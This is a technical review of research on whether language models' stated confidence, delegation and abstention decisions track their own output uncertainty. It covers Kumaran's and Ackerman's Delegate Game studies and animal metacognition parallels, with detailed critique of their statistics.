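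An appendix examines the logits of the confidence number, not of the answer options. For Maverick and Qwen3 235B on MMLU, multiples of five received 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability among the leading tokens on the 0–100 scale, and 67.3% and 69.8% on the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang attribute the fall to a shortage of familiar round numbers on the shorter scale. However, multiples of five make up 24% of the numbers from 0 to 20 and 21% of those from 0 to 100. A simpler explanation is that on the shorter scale 90% and 95% become 18 and 19, which are not multiples of five.

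They also take the results as support for the idea that models favour certain numbers because they were common in training text, but the appendix does not measure how common any number was. It also cannot show whether stated confidence follows the option distribution. It does offer a way around the clustering. A researcher with access to these probabilities could average the possible replies, weighted by their probability, to get a measure that varies even when the model's actual reply is always 95.

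### Numbers, labelled classes and the timing of the request

Kumaran compared stating confidence as a whole number with choosing one of ten labelled classes, and found neither clearly better. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers and 0.53 to 0.65 for classes. Calibrated token confidence did better than either, at 0.62 to 0.80.

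For a single model, though, the format can make a large difference. When asked for a number, Gemma 4 31B replied 100 for nearly all its MMLU-Pro answers. Its AUROC could have been at most about 0.51, even if every lower number had gone to a wrong answer. Its class replies about the same answers, however, correlated at 0.35 with its token confidence. A researcher who asked only for numbers might have concluded that Gemma 4 had almost no information about its own uncertainty.

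This comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the prompts differed in other ways that could have affected the replies. The class prompt had ten choices, while the number prompt had 101 and gave 70 as an example of moderate confidence. A cleaner test would compare ten labelled classes with ten bare numbers in otherwise identical prompts.

Stated confidence also depends on when and how it is requested. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of measuring confidence. On factual questions with one correct answer, Llama 3.1 70B's average stated confidence was 94.8% when it gave its confidence along with its answer, 81.9% when it gave several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and 63.6% when it was questioned in a follow-up prompt about the answer it had already given.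 Its accuracy was 48.0%. A uniform shift of this kind would leave a correlation unchanged but greatly alter ECE and any decision based on a fixed threshold.

### The range of difficulty

A correlation can change with how much the questions vary in difficulty, even when the model, prompt and scale stay the same. Suppose a model answers eight questions, and its stated confidence is always 20 points above or below its top-option probability.

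| Top-option probability | Stated confidence on two questions |
|---|---|
| 35% | 15%, 55% |
| 50% | 30%, 70% |
| 65% | 45%, 85% |
| 80% | 60%, 100% |

Pearson's r is 0.64 for all eight questions but 0.35 for the four in the last two rows. The errors in the model's reported uncertainty are the same size in both cases. The correlation is lower for the four questions because their probabilities vary less, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

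Pooling can have the opposite effect. Suppose a hard set has four questions, one for each combination of a top-option probability of 40% or 50% and a stated confidence of 30% or 50%. An easy set is built the same way, with probabilities of 80% or 90% and stated confidence of 70% or 90%. The correlation is zero within each set but 0.87 when the sets are combined, entirely because both measures are higher on the easy set.

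AUROC has the same weakness. Suppose a model states 90% on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then states 50% on each of 100 hard questions and gets 50 right. Within each set, its stated confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5, but for the combined set it is 0.74. The model could achieve this by using surface cues alone to tell easy questions from hard ones.

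Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting results separately for each question set, as Kumaran and colleagues did, or by calculating a partial correlation, which removes what difficulty explains in both measures. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that gave the right answer. Controlling for this measure is reasonable for other models, but for GPT-4o it would also remove some of the uncertainty being studied.

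Reporting results separately for each question set does not make them comparable. In Kumaran's study, accuracy was 54% to 65% on SimpleQA and 29% to 49% on MMLU-Pro, and MMLU-Pro questions had ten options instead of four. A lower correlation on one set therefore does not by itself show that the model tracks its uncertainty less well there. The same caution applies to comparing delegation.

### How researchers make the wrong options

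Output uncertainty on a multiple-choice question also depends on the wrong options. SimpleQA originally had none, so Kumaran and colleagues made it multiple-choice by having a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, write three for each question: one similar to the correct answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. In their example about the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, these were Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and Golden Gate.

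A model can reject Golden Gate without knowing anything about the award, because Golden Gate is not a person. Eliminating it raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33% and lowers the maximum entropy from 2 bits to 1.58. Using three plausible names as the wrong options would produce different measurements for the same question and model.

The invented logits used earlier for this question gave the correct answer a probability of 0.70, with an entropy of 1.07 bits. Replacing Golden Gate with another plausible name that has the same logit as Kazuo Tanaka, while keeping the other logits the same, would lower the correct answer's probability to 0.56 and raise the entropy to 1.55 bits. The logit gap would still be 1, because it depends only on the two leading options.

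The model's knowledge of the award is the same in both versions. If its stated confidence reflects that knowledge and not the competition among the options, stated confidence and output uncertainty will agree to a different extent in each version. Two studies that both report SimpleQA results may therefore have measured output uncertainty on importantly different versions of its questions.

The source of the wrong options could also matter. Gemma 3 27B, one of the models tested, might be especially likely to choose wrong answers from Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model in the same family, although the study does not test this.

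### An unusually high AUROC for GPT-4o

Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's calibrated token confidence on SimpleQA. Kumaran's later study also tested GPT-4o, using questions made in the same way, but no model scored above 0.80 on either question set. With about 1,000 questions, sampling error is far too small to explain a difference of 0.10 or more.

Other results in the earlier paper suggest that 0.90 is too high for the usual AUROC, which compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones. The paper's model of abstention implies that GPT-4o's calibrated confidence had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. With that spread and an accuracy of 63.7%, well-calibrated confidence should give an AUROC of about 0.75, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions. An AUROC of 0.90 would require a standard deviation of about 30 points.

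The paper reports the figure alongside the calibration results and does not explain how it differs from the AUROC of 0.62 given for Gemma 3 27B. The calculation for GPT-4o may have included the probabilities of all four options, not only that of the chosen one. It would then measure how well the model picks out correct options, which is easier than judging which of its chosen answers are right. Suppose a model always gives its chosen option 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, and is right 64% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5 for chosen answers, because its confidence in them never varies, but 0.76 if every option is scored separately. This explanation is a guess, but until someone confirms the calculation, 0.62 to 0.80 is the safer range for models of this kind.

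Temperature scaling can change AUROC when questions have four options, because it can change the order of confidence values, as in the earlier example. The paper also states, incorrectly, that scaling preserves this order and therefore cannot change AUROC.

### Questions with several correct answers

Most of this research assumes that each question has one correct answer. Suppose instead that a question asks which number is prime and offers 7, 11, 12 and 15. A model that knows 7 and 11 are both prime might give each a probability of 0.5. Its entropy would be 1 bit and its logit gap 0, which both indicate considerable uncertainty, even though the model would always choose a correct answer.

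Wang and colleagues studied this problem with free-text answers. They built a set of 12,000 factual questions on six subjects, including awards, rivers and mathematics. Each question has one, two, four or six correct answers. In a typical question, the model must name one person who received a particular award between two given years, and a wider range of years allows more correct answers. They tested models released in 2024 from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 70B.

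| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Confidence stated in a follow-up | 63.6% | 54.4% |
| Confidence from the answer's token probabilities | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| P(True), with other candidate answers shown | 88.1% | 87.8% |

Accuracy rose with the number of correct answers a question had, but nearly every measure of confidence fell. Confidence fell most, from 81.9% to 56.9%, when the prompt asked for several candidate answers with a confidence for each. Measures based on agreement among samples fell by 13 to 16 points. These measures treat switching between correct answers as doubt, for example when a model names two different painkillers across 20 replies and 18 of the replies are right. Semantic entropy has the same problem,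 because it counts different correct answers as separate meanings.

Calibration sometimes improved when confidence fell. The confidence that Llama stated with its answer started far too high, so the drop narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy from 47 points to 31. In the follow-up, the model went from 16 points overconfident to 7 points underconfident.

Accuracy and token probability usually rise together, but on these questions accuracy rose while token probabilities fell. Stated confidence also fell, which suggests that it partly follows output uncertainty even where that uncertainty is misleading. This evidence is weak because it rests on averages and the questions also differ in other ways, such as the range of years. A stronger test would compare stated confidence with token probability question by question.

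Agreement among samples was 15.4 points lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 5.6 points lower for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models know more of the correct answers and so switch among them more often.

When they mixed questions with different numbers of correct answers, AUROC fell for most methods. Mixing them weakens the relationship between confidence and correctness because the questions with higher accuracy have lower confidence. But it could strengthen the correlation between stated confidence and token probability, since both fall as the number of correct answers rises. A mixed question set could make a model seem better at reporting its output uncertainty and worse at recognising its mistakes.

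To fix this, Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of using only the most likely one. If a model divides its probability between two correct painkillers, the total stays high. They report that this method gave the best calibration on mixed questions and still worked well when there was only one correct answer. It depends on wrong guesses being scattered across many unlikely answers, because a model that divided its probability between two wrong painkillers would get the same high total.

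## Delegation games

Stated confidence depends partly on the reply scale and on the model's preference for round numbers. A decision to delegate avoids both problems, because the model only has to answer a question or hand it over. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the main test of this kind, many models delegated more often on questions they had been uncertain about, but the relationship was modest. Only one model did better by choosing question by question than it would have by always answering or always delegating.

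### Opt-out tests with animals

Psychologists usually study people's confidence by asking about it. Animals can't reply, so researchers let them decline difficult trials and record which ones they decline. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes the first such experiment, which J. D. Smith and others published in 1995. A dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if it was exactly 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. The closer a lower tone came to 2,100 Hz, the more mistakes the dolphin made. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed it after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

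Hampton points out that the dolphin could have done this without any access to its own uncertainty. It may have learned that tones in a certain range rarely led to a reward, or it may have reacted to its own hesitation. Response competition could also explain the behavior. All three paddles were available at once, so the dolphin could have pressed the new one by default when it had no strong tendency to press either of the original two.

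In 2001, Hampton tested monkeys in a way that excludes response competition. Each monkey saw an image and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test or decline it. The possible answers were not yet on the screen, so they could not compete with the option to decline. A correct answer earned a favoured reward, while declining always earned a less desirable one. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test. They did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take, and when Hampton showed them no image to remember, they nearly always declined.

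*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes. It also discusses the difficulty of telling from behaviour alone whether an animal knows that it is uncertain, since an animal can act on its uncertainty without knowing that it is uncertain.

Language models can report their confidence, but Ackerman still prefers to avoid self-report because a model can produce a plausible rating by imitating people's accounts of their own doubts in its training data. Such a rating would not help in the Delegate Game, where the model has to act on any information it has about its own certainty, under rules that are unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

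### How the Delegate Game works

Ackerman published the study in September 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. He gives the number of models as 17, but his table lists 16, released between February 2024 and August 2025. He ran two of these both with and without thinking (a chain of reasoning before the answer).

He used 447 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, and 500 short-answer questions from SimpleQA. Because the two sets differ in both question type and answer format, he also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to separate the two effects. Claude Opus 4 wrote plausible wrong options for the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Three models from other companies judged any short answer that did not exactly match the reference answer, and he excluded answers on which they reached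 no consensus.

Each model first takes a baseline test in which it can't delegate. Ackerman records whether each answer is right and, for multiple-choice questions, the probability distribution over the options if the model returns one. The models averaged 48% correct on the multiple-choice sets and about 23% on the short-answer sets.

The game takes place in a new prompt, which opens with 50 example questions from the same set, each showing the model's own baseline answer and whether a teammate got the question right. Ackerman simulates the teammate and does not show its answers. In the standard version, he does not tell the model which of its own answers were right. The model can estimate its teammate's accuracy from the examples, but has to judge its own chances of answering correctly some other way.

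The prompt then gives the model a question that was not among the examples. The model either answers it or replies "T" to hand it to the teammate. Ackerman records this decision at temperature 0 and compares it with the model's baseline result on the same question.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, while its teammate is right 60% of the time on both halves. The team scores 50% if the model answers everything and 60% if it delegates everything. If the model delegates only the half it usually gets wrong, the team scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%.

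Less precise delegation gains much less. If the model delegates a share h of the hard questions and a share e of the easy ones, the team's accuracy is

A = 0.5 + 0.2h − 0.1e

The table shows the result for several policies. It also shows how delegating correlates with the question being hard and with a wrong answer in the baseline test.

| Hard questions delegated | Easy questions delegated | Team accuracy | Correlation with hard question | Correlation with wrong answer |
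|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 30% | 61% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0% | 54% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | undefined | undefined |

A model that delegates 70% of the hard questions and 30% of the easy ones is clearly using information about its own chances of answering correctly, but its team scores only one point more than if the model had delegated every question. A model that delegates 20% of the hard questions and none of the easy ones never delegates a question it should have kept, but its team still scores lower than if the model had delegated every question.

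Even under the best policy, decisions to defer correlate at only 0.60 with wrong answers, because the model gets some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong, and it cannot predict which.

### Results

Ackerman reports partial correlations, which remove what surface cues to a question's difficulty explain in both of the quantities compared. Positive values mean that the model tended to delegate questions it had got wrong, or had been uncertain about, in the baseline test.

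The highest partial correlation with baseline correctness, for any model on any of the four question sets, was 0.3. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, but few models had significant correlations on all four sets. Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32) or between multiple-choice and short-answer versions (P = 0.08).

These figures are low partly because the models' uncertainty was a mediocre predictor of their mistakes. Top-option probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. A model that delegated exactly when it was uncertain would therefore still have delegated many questions it could have answered correctly.

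Entropy in the baseline test is a more direct way to check whether delegation tracks output uncertainty. Ackerman calculated it only for multiple-choice questions and models that returned token probabilities. Most of these models had significant partial correlations between entropy and delegation on both multiple-choice sets, and the highest was nearly 0.5. This is close to the top of the range for stated confidence in earlier studies, although those studies did not control for surface cues and used different questions.

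More capable models generally had higher correlations. Ackerman describes this as a trend towards newer models, but he ordered the models roughly by capability. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so we can't tell from his data whether the trend reflects recency or capability. The trend was significant for entropy, and it was significant for correctness on every set except the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models he tested, were exceptions to the trend, and both did worse than he expected.

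The models had much more limited success at the game itself. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA, both in their original formats. In most other cases, the team scored well below the better player. As in the worked example, a model's decisions can correlate with its uncertainty without making delegation worthwhile.

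The choice of measure also affects how much better models seem to judge their reasoning than their factual knowledge. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, used accuracy lift, which is the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer minus its baseline accuracy on all the questions in the game. Eight of 11 models had above-chance lift on GPQA, which tests reasoning, but only two did on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. When Ackerman instead correlated delegation with baseline correctness, most models had a significant correlation on every question set, up to 0.32, and the difference between the sets was much smaller.

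Accuracy lift is misleading because it also depends on how often a model delegates and whether it changes its answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o delegated too rarely, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too often, and DeepSeek's model changed too many right answers to wrong ones. In the worked example, the model that delegates only a fifth of the hard questions chooses perfectly which questions to delegate, but its lift is 3 points.

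### Surface cues

Hampton distinguishes private from public mechanisms. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, only you can search your memory to find out. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, the friend can predict your success about as well as you can. A model that delegates a question because the question is long or full of symbols relies on public information.

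Ackerman controlled for several cues of this kind. For GPQA, he used the scientific field and a human difficulty rating. For SimpleQA, he used the topic and the type of answer, such as a number. For both, he also used question length and the percentage of characters that were not letters. If a model returned token probabilities, he also asked it what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. The model chose from seven ranges, and he averaged their midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gave each range.

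These cues often predicted delegation at least as well as baseline correctness or entropy did. In nearly 30% of the cases where a cue significantly predicted delegation, models used it badly, delegating more on the kind of question they tended to get right. For example, several models often delegated factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

The comparison between cues and entropy is somewhat biased towards the cues, because Ackerman combined several of them into one correlation, and a combination of predictors always fits a little by chance. With 500 questions, ten cues unrelated to delegation would have a combined correlation with it of about 0.14. This is too small to explain the effect of the cues, but it matters when the correlations being compared are between 0.2 and 0.4.

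*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) helps explain why delegating by apparent difficulty works poorly. It tested whether models rated the questions they got wrong as harder for students. For most models the AUROC was about 0.55, barely above chance. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that models lack an internal signal of what they can do, because a model could track its own uncertainty well and not use it when estimating how students would do.

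Ackerman's list of cues may be incomplete, but his controls may also remove some of the effect he was looking for. When a model estimates how many people know an answer, it may draw on its own uncertainty about that answer, so controlling for the estimate also controls for some of that uncertainty.

A stricter control, based on Singh and colleagues' input-only classifiers, would be to predict the model's baseline entropy from each question's text alone. If delegation still followed the part of entropy that the classifier could not predict, surface cues would be a much less likely explanation. Singh and colleagues did not test the Delegate Game.

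### Comparisons with self-report and passing

Ackerman also asked the models that returned token probabilities to rate their confidence of getting each question right, using eight ranges from below 5% to above 90%. He compared these ratings with the probability that the model would answer rather than delegate in the game. After he controlled for surface cues, the probability of answering was more closely related to baseline entropy than the ratings were in most cases. After he controlled for entropy, the ratings were usually more closely related to surface cues than the probability of answering was.

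This suggests that delegation reveals more about a model's output uncertainty than asking for a confidence rating, but the two prompts differ in several ways. The game includes 50 example questions with the model's own answers, while the rating prompt has no examples. In the game, the model must also be ready to answer in the same reply, so it has to work out which option is best. To give a rating, it only has to choose a letter that stands for a confidence range, and it may never settle on an answer.

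Ackerman asked for confidence before the model had answered, whereas both Kumaran and Kumar and colleagues asked afterwards. His comparison therefore does not show that delegation tracks uncertainty better than confidence stated after answering does.

The Pass Game is a simpler variant with no teammate. The model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and can pass instead. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it should pass when p is below 50%. The results were broadly similar to those of the Delegate Game.

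The models' estimates of how many people would know the answer predicted passing better than delegating (AUROC difference of 0.07, P = 0.005). Baseline entropy predicted delegating slightly better than passing, but the difference was not quite significant (0.036, P = 0.057). Adding a teammate therefore seems to make models rely somewhat less on general difficulty, though the evidence that they rely more on their own uncertainty is weaker.

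### Competition between the answers and "T"

Response competition is a problem for language models too. In the main game, a multiple-choice reply is either one of four answer letters or "T", and softmax divides the probability among all five. Suppose "T" has a probability of 0.30 on two questions, and the model runs at temperature 0. If the four answers to the first question have probabilities of 0.49, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07, the model answers. If those to the second have probabilities of 0.28, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, it delegates.

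The model is equally inclined to delegate both questions. It delegates the more uncertain one only because the probability of answering is divided among several answers, leaving each less likely than "T", the choice to delegate. Entropy would predict these decisions well, even though nothing in the network had used uncertainty to decide whether to delegate. The probability of "T" can also fall while its raw score stays the same, if the raw score of the leading answer rises.

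Ackerman tested this objection with a decision-only version of the game. The first prompt contains the question, and the model replies only with a token for "answer" or "delegate". If it chooses to answer, a second prompt repeats the question and the model gives its answer. The answer letters are no longer valid replies to the first prompt, so the probability of answering is not divided among them.

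The models Ackerman tested still generally delegated more on questions with higher baseline entropy, but the relationship was weaker. Response competition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although it may explain part of it. Ackerman suggests that the relationship may also have weakened because the awkward two-stage instructions confused the models. It probably also weakened because he chose models that had done well in the main game. Some of them probably did well partly by luck, so their results would tend to fall in any second test.

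In a parallel from animal research, Hampton (2019) reports that declining tests improves monkeys' accuracy more when they can see the test than when they must decide beforehand. He suggests that seeing the test gives them more information about its difficulty. Still, *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) reports that six monkeys judged their memory accurately both before and during tests. A weaker result for decisions made separately from the test could reflect the loss of useful information as well as the removal of competition.

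The parallel is limited because Hampton's monkeys decided before they saw the test, whereas a model in the decision-only game has already read the question. The decision-only version rules out direct competition between replies, but the model could still use surface cues in the question. It could also work out candidate answers internally, and their closeness could affect its decision. That would be the kind of access to uncertainty that Ackerman was trying to detect, rather than an artefact.

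### Why the correlations are not higher

Some models rarely delegate, whatever their uncertainty. Almost all the models delegated more to better teammates, so they made some use of the examples, but several were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had got all 50 right. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on four question sets each and found a significant bias towards answering in 15 of the 16 cases. He suspects that training on human feedback produced this bias, and thinks the bias may explain GPT-5's weak results.

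His measure of this bias for all models is

bias = FPR × t − FNR × (1 − t)

where t is the teammate's accuracy, FPR is the percentage of questions the model answered in the game despite having got them wrong in the baseline test, and FNR is the percentage it delegated despite having got them right. A positive value indicates too much answering. Delegating exactly the hard half in the worked example gives 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is close to zero, as it should be.

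The measure is less accurate when the teammate is very strong or very weak. If the teammate were right 90% of the time, the model should delegate every question, but doing so would give a bias of −0.05 and make it look underconfident. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also compared the probability of the model's top option on each question with the teammate's accuracy. Raw probabilities are usually too high, so this comparison tends to make models look less reluctant to delegate than they are.

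A strong bias toward delegating or toward answering also limits the correlation. If entropy followed a bell curve, its correlation with a yes-or-no decision could not exceed 0.80 for a model that delegated half of the questions, 0.58 for one that delegated 10%, or 0.47 for one that delegated 5%. Real entropies do not follow a bell curve, so the exact limits differ, but Ackerman compares the best result with a possible 1.0, which makes it look weaker than it is.

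Other models have the opposite bias. In one example, Grok 3 delegated a question about the video game *Terraria* after seeing that its teammate had answered only 5 of 50 questions correctly. Grok 3's own baseline answer to the question had an average token probability of 0.74. When delegating, it also stated the answer it would have given, which matched its baseline answer. The interim report found much the same biases when there was no teammate, so they do not seem to come from misjudging the teammate.

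Another of Ackerman's experiments offers weak support for the view that OpenAI's models have more self-knowledge than their delegation suggests. In the Second Chance Game, he told models that their baseline answer to a question was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to predict what it would have answered. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose success on both multiple-choice sets he could not explain by a simpler strategy. The support is weak because the game tests whether a model knows which answer it would give, not how certain that answer is, and because even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

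Changes in context are a second likely cause of low correlations. When models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those in the baseline test. The rate across all questions is probably higher, because this figure excludes delegated questions, on which models were generally less certain. Nothing in the game gave models a reason to change their answers, so the longer prompt must have affected them. A model may have acted on its uncertainty at the time of the game, which the baseline entropy only approximates.

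Weaker models changed their answers more often, which could also create a false trend in favour of stronger ones. When Ackerman removed the questions with changed answers, the stronger models' advantage shrank but did not disappear.

Once models in thinking mode have reasoned their way to an answer, their entropy is close to zero on nearly every question. Low correlations for these models therefore mainly reflect a measurement problem, and are weak evidence about whether the models were uncertain earlier in their reasoning or used that uncertainty to decide.

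A model may also have a signal of its uncertainty but use it badly. Ackerman suggests that this is true of Claude Opus 4.1. The model often explained its decisions unless he told it to reply with a single letter. In these explanations, it estimated its teammate's accuracy at 36% to 38%, close to the true 40%. The prompt gave no information about the model's own accuracy, so it made up figures, which ranged from 22% to 64%. It delegated when it claimed 22% and answered when it claimed 64%.

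Ackerman takes these contradictions as a sign that no real internal signal guided the decisions. They are weak evidence for that, because a model could delegate for one reason and then write down another. The explanations are self-reports, which he designed the game to avoid relying on.

### Replications and criticism

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the Delegate Game. Ackerman repeated it for some models with different random seeds, which changed the examples and the questions. The results stayed within the original confidence intervals, and more capable models again did better. The findings are therefore unlikely to depend on a particular selection of questions, but the repetitions used the original design, including its list of surface cues.

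In his summary for ICLR, Ackerman describes the models' metacognition, the ability to monitor and control their internal states, as "limited but real". He acknowledges that he could not rule out every surface cue, and that companies may have trained their models to recognise the types of question they are good at. A model could then delegate sensibly based on the type of question, without using its uncertainty about the particular answer. But he notes that models from several companies succeeded, and that they did as well on obscure facts, which companies are unlikely to have prepared them for, as on science questions.

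Singh and colleagues set a higher standard. They argue that a test of introspection must require information that the input doesn't provide, and must also show that the model represents its own internal states as such. A system could meet the first requirement without the second. For example, it could follow a fixed rule to delegate whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. Its decisions would then depend on its internal state, but it would not need to represent that state as uncertainty. Subias and colleagues describe the same difficulty for animals.

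The objection matters less for the narrower question of whether delegation tracks output uncertainty, since a fixed rule of this kind would be enough for that. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, leaves open the broader question of whether models are capable of genuine metacognition or are reproducing memorised patterns. Ackerman proposes looking for the activations that carry the confidence signal, because in his experiments he could only infer the signal from the models' decisions.

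## Abstention, instructed thresholds and bets

Kumaran and colleagues found that four models abstained more often on questions where their token confidence had been low, and when instructed to answer only at a higher level of confidence. Other studies found that stating a penalty for errors had little effect, and that models often acted inconsistently with the confidence they had reported.

### Free abstention

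Kumaran and colleagues first had each model answer the 1,000 SimpleQA questions with no way to abstain, then asked the same questions again with "5" as an abstention option. In the second prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one among its options. They told the model to choose "5" if it saw no clearly correct answer, because "It's better to be safe than sorry."

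GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on the full set to 69.1% on the questions it answered. Compared with answering every question, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, so it lost about 1.5 right answers for every error it avoided. If it had abstained at random, it would have lost about 1.8.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Abstained | Accuracy on the rest | Right answers lost per error avoided | Same, abstaining at random |
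|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Two of these accuracies differ from the published ones. The paper gives 60.5% for Gemma 3 and 73.1% for Qwen, but its published shares of right and wrong answers imply 57.1% and 71.4%. The Gemma 3 figure apparently comes from subtracting the wrong answers instead of the abstentions when counting answered questions. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

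### The indifference point

To test whether abstention follows output uncertainty, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability:

Pr(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁C)))

C is the calibrated token confidence from the first run, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o, β₁ was −4.87, so near the middle of the curve, a 0.1 increase in C lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

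The indifference point is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues estimate it at 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 3. The change from abstaining to answering is gradual, so GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time at 20 percentage points above its indifference point.

The 77% figure is uncertain. The indifference point in this model is −β₀/β₁, which is 56% with the published coefficients (2.746 and −4.871). A model with more predictors does give about 77% for a typical question. Neither value fits GPT-4o's behaviour well. Its calibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, so its average confidence must have been within 3.7 points of its 63.7% accuracy. With an indifference point of 56%, it would have answered most questions, but it abstained on 56.6% of them. With an indifference point of 77%, it would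 have abstained on about 60% to 67%. The observed rate suggests a value between roughly 66% and 74%.

### Difficulty, topic and retrieval

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstention much better than the other predictors Kumaran and colleagues tested. They compared them by pseudo-R², which is 0 for a statistical model with no predictors and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Single predictor | Pseudo-R² |
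|---|---|
| Calibrated token confidence | 0.106 |
| Question difficulty | 0.019 |
| Sentence embedding of the question | 0.017 |
| Retrieval score | 0.005 |

Difficulty was again measured by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so it can reflect topic and question type. The retrieval score measured how closely a question matched the text of Wikipedia articles found by searching for that question.

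These results count against the idea that GPT-4o abstained only because of a question's topic or general difficulty. However, some of the rival measures were crude. The Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which were scored 0. The embeddings left out the answer options, and the ten components used in the analysis kept only 23% of the variation between questions. Input-only classifiers like those of Singh and colleagues would again be a stricter test.

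Even the best predictor leaves most of the variation in abstention unexplained, and the result depends heavily on calibration. With the control variables included, calibrated confidence gave a pseudo-R² of 0.153 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.063 for the raw probability and 0.044 for the controls alone. For Qwen, adding the raw probability to the controls did not measurably improve the fit. As with the correlations, the raw probabilities probably vary too little to predict much. The logit gap might predict abstention better, but the study did not test it.

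### Instructed thresholds

In another phase, the prompt set an explicit confidence threshold, T%. It told the model to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was correct. The model was to give its answer if the estimate was above T%, and otherwise to reply "5" to seek the advice of an oracle, described as a model that knows every answer. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, giving 11,000 decisions for GPT-4o.

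GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by about 1.1 points for every ten-point increase in the threshold. The threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.105. Adding confidence from the first run raised it to 0.241.

Setting the chance of abstaining to 50% in the fitted model and solving for the threshold gives

T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6

where C is now a percentage. At 80% confidence, this is 144 − 97.6, or about 46%. A model that obeyed exactly, with calibrated token confidence as its private estimate, would have a T₅₀ of 80%. GPT-4o was therefore much too cautious by this standard. The rule gives 10% at a confidence of 60% and only 82% at full confidence, so it never reaches the threshold that the instruction implies.

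Abstention also increased gradually with the threshold. For an answer with 80% confidence, the fitted chance of abstaining rose from 18% at a threshold of 0 to 85% at a threshold of 100. Following the threshold exactly would mean a jump from 0% to 100% as it passed 80.

The models may have been cautious partly because the prompt set no penalty for asking the oracle for advice. A model aiming for a correct final answer therefore had good reason to ask every time.

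The other models followed different rules. The fitted equations also contain a term for question difficulty, which the published rule omits. The difficulty score is 0 for the hardest questions, which GPT-4o never got right in 20 attempts, so omitting the term gives the rule for those questions. The last column includes the term at average difficulty.

| Model | Weight on confidence | Constant | T₅₀ at 80% confidence, as published | T₅₀ at average difficulty |
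|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 97% |
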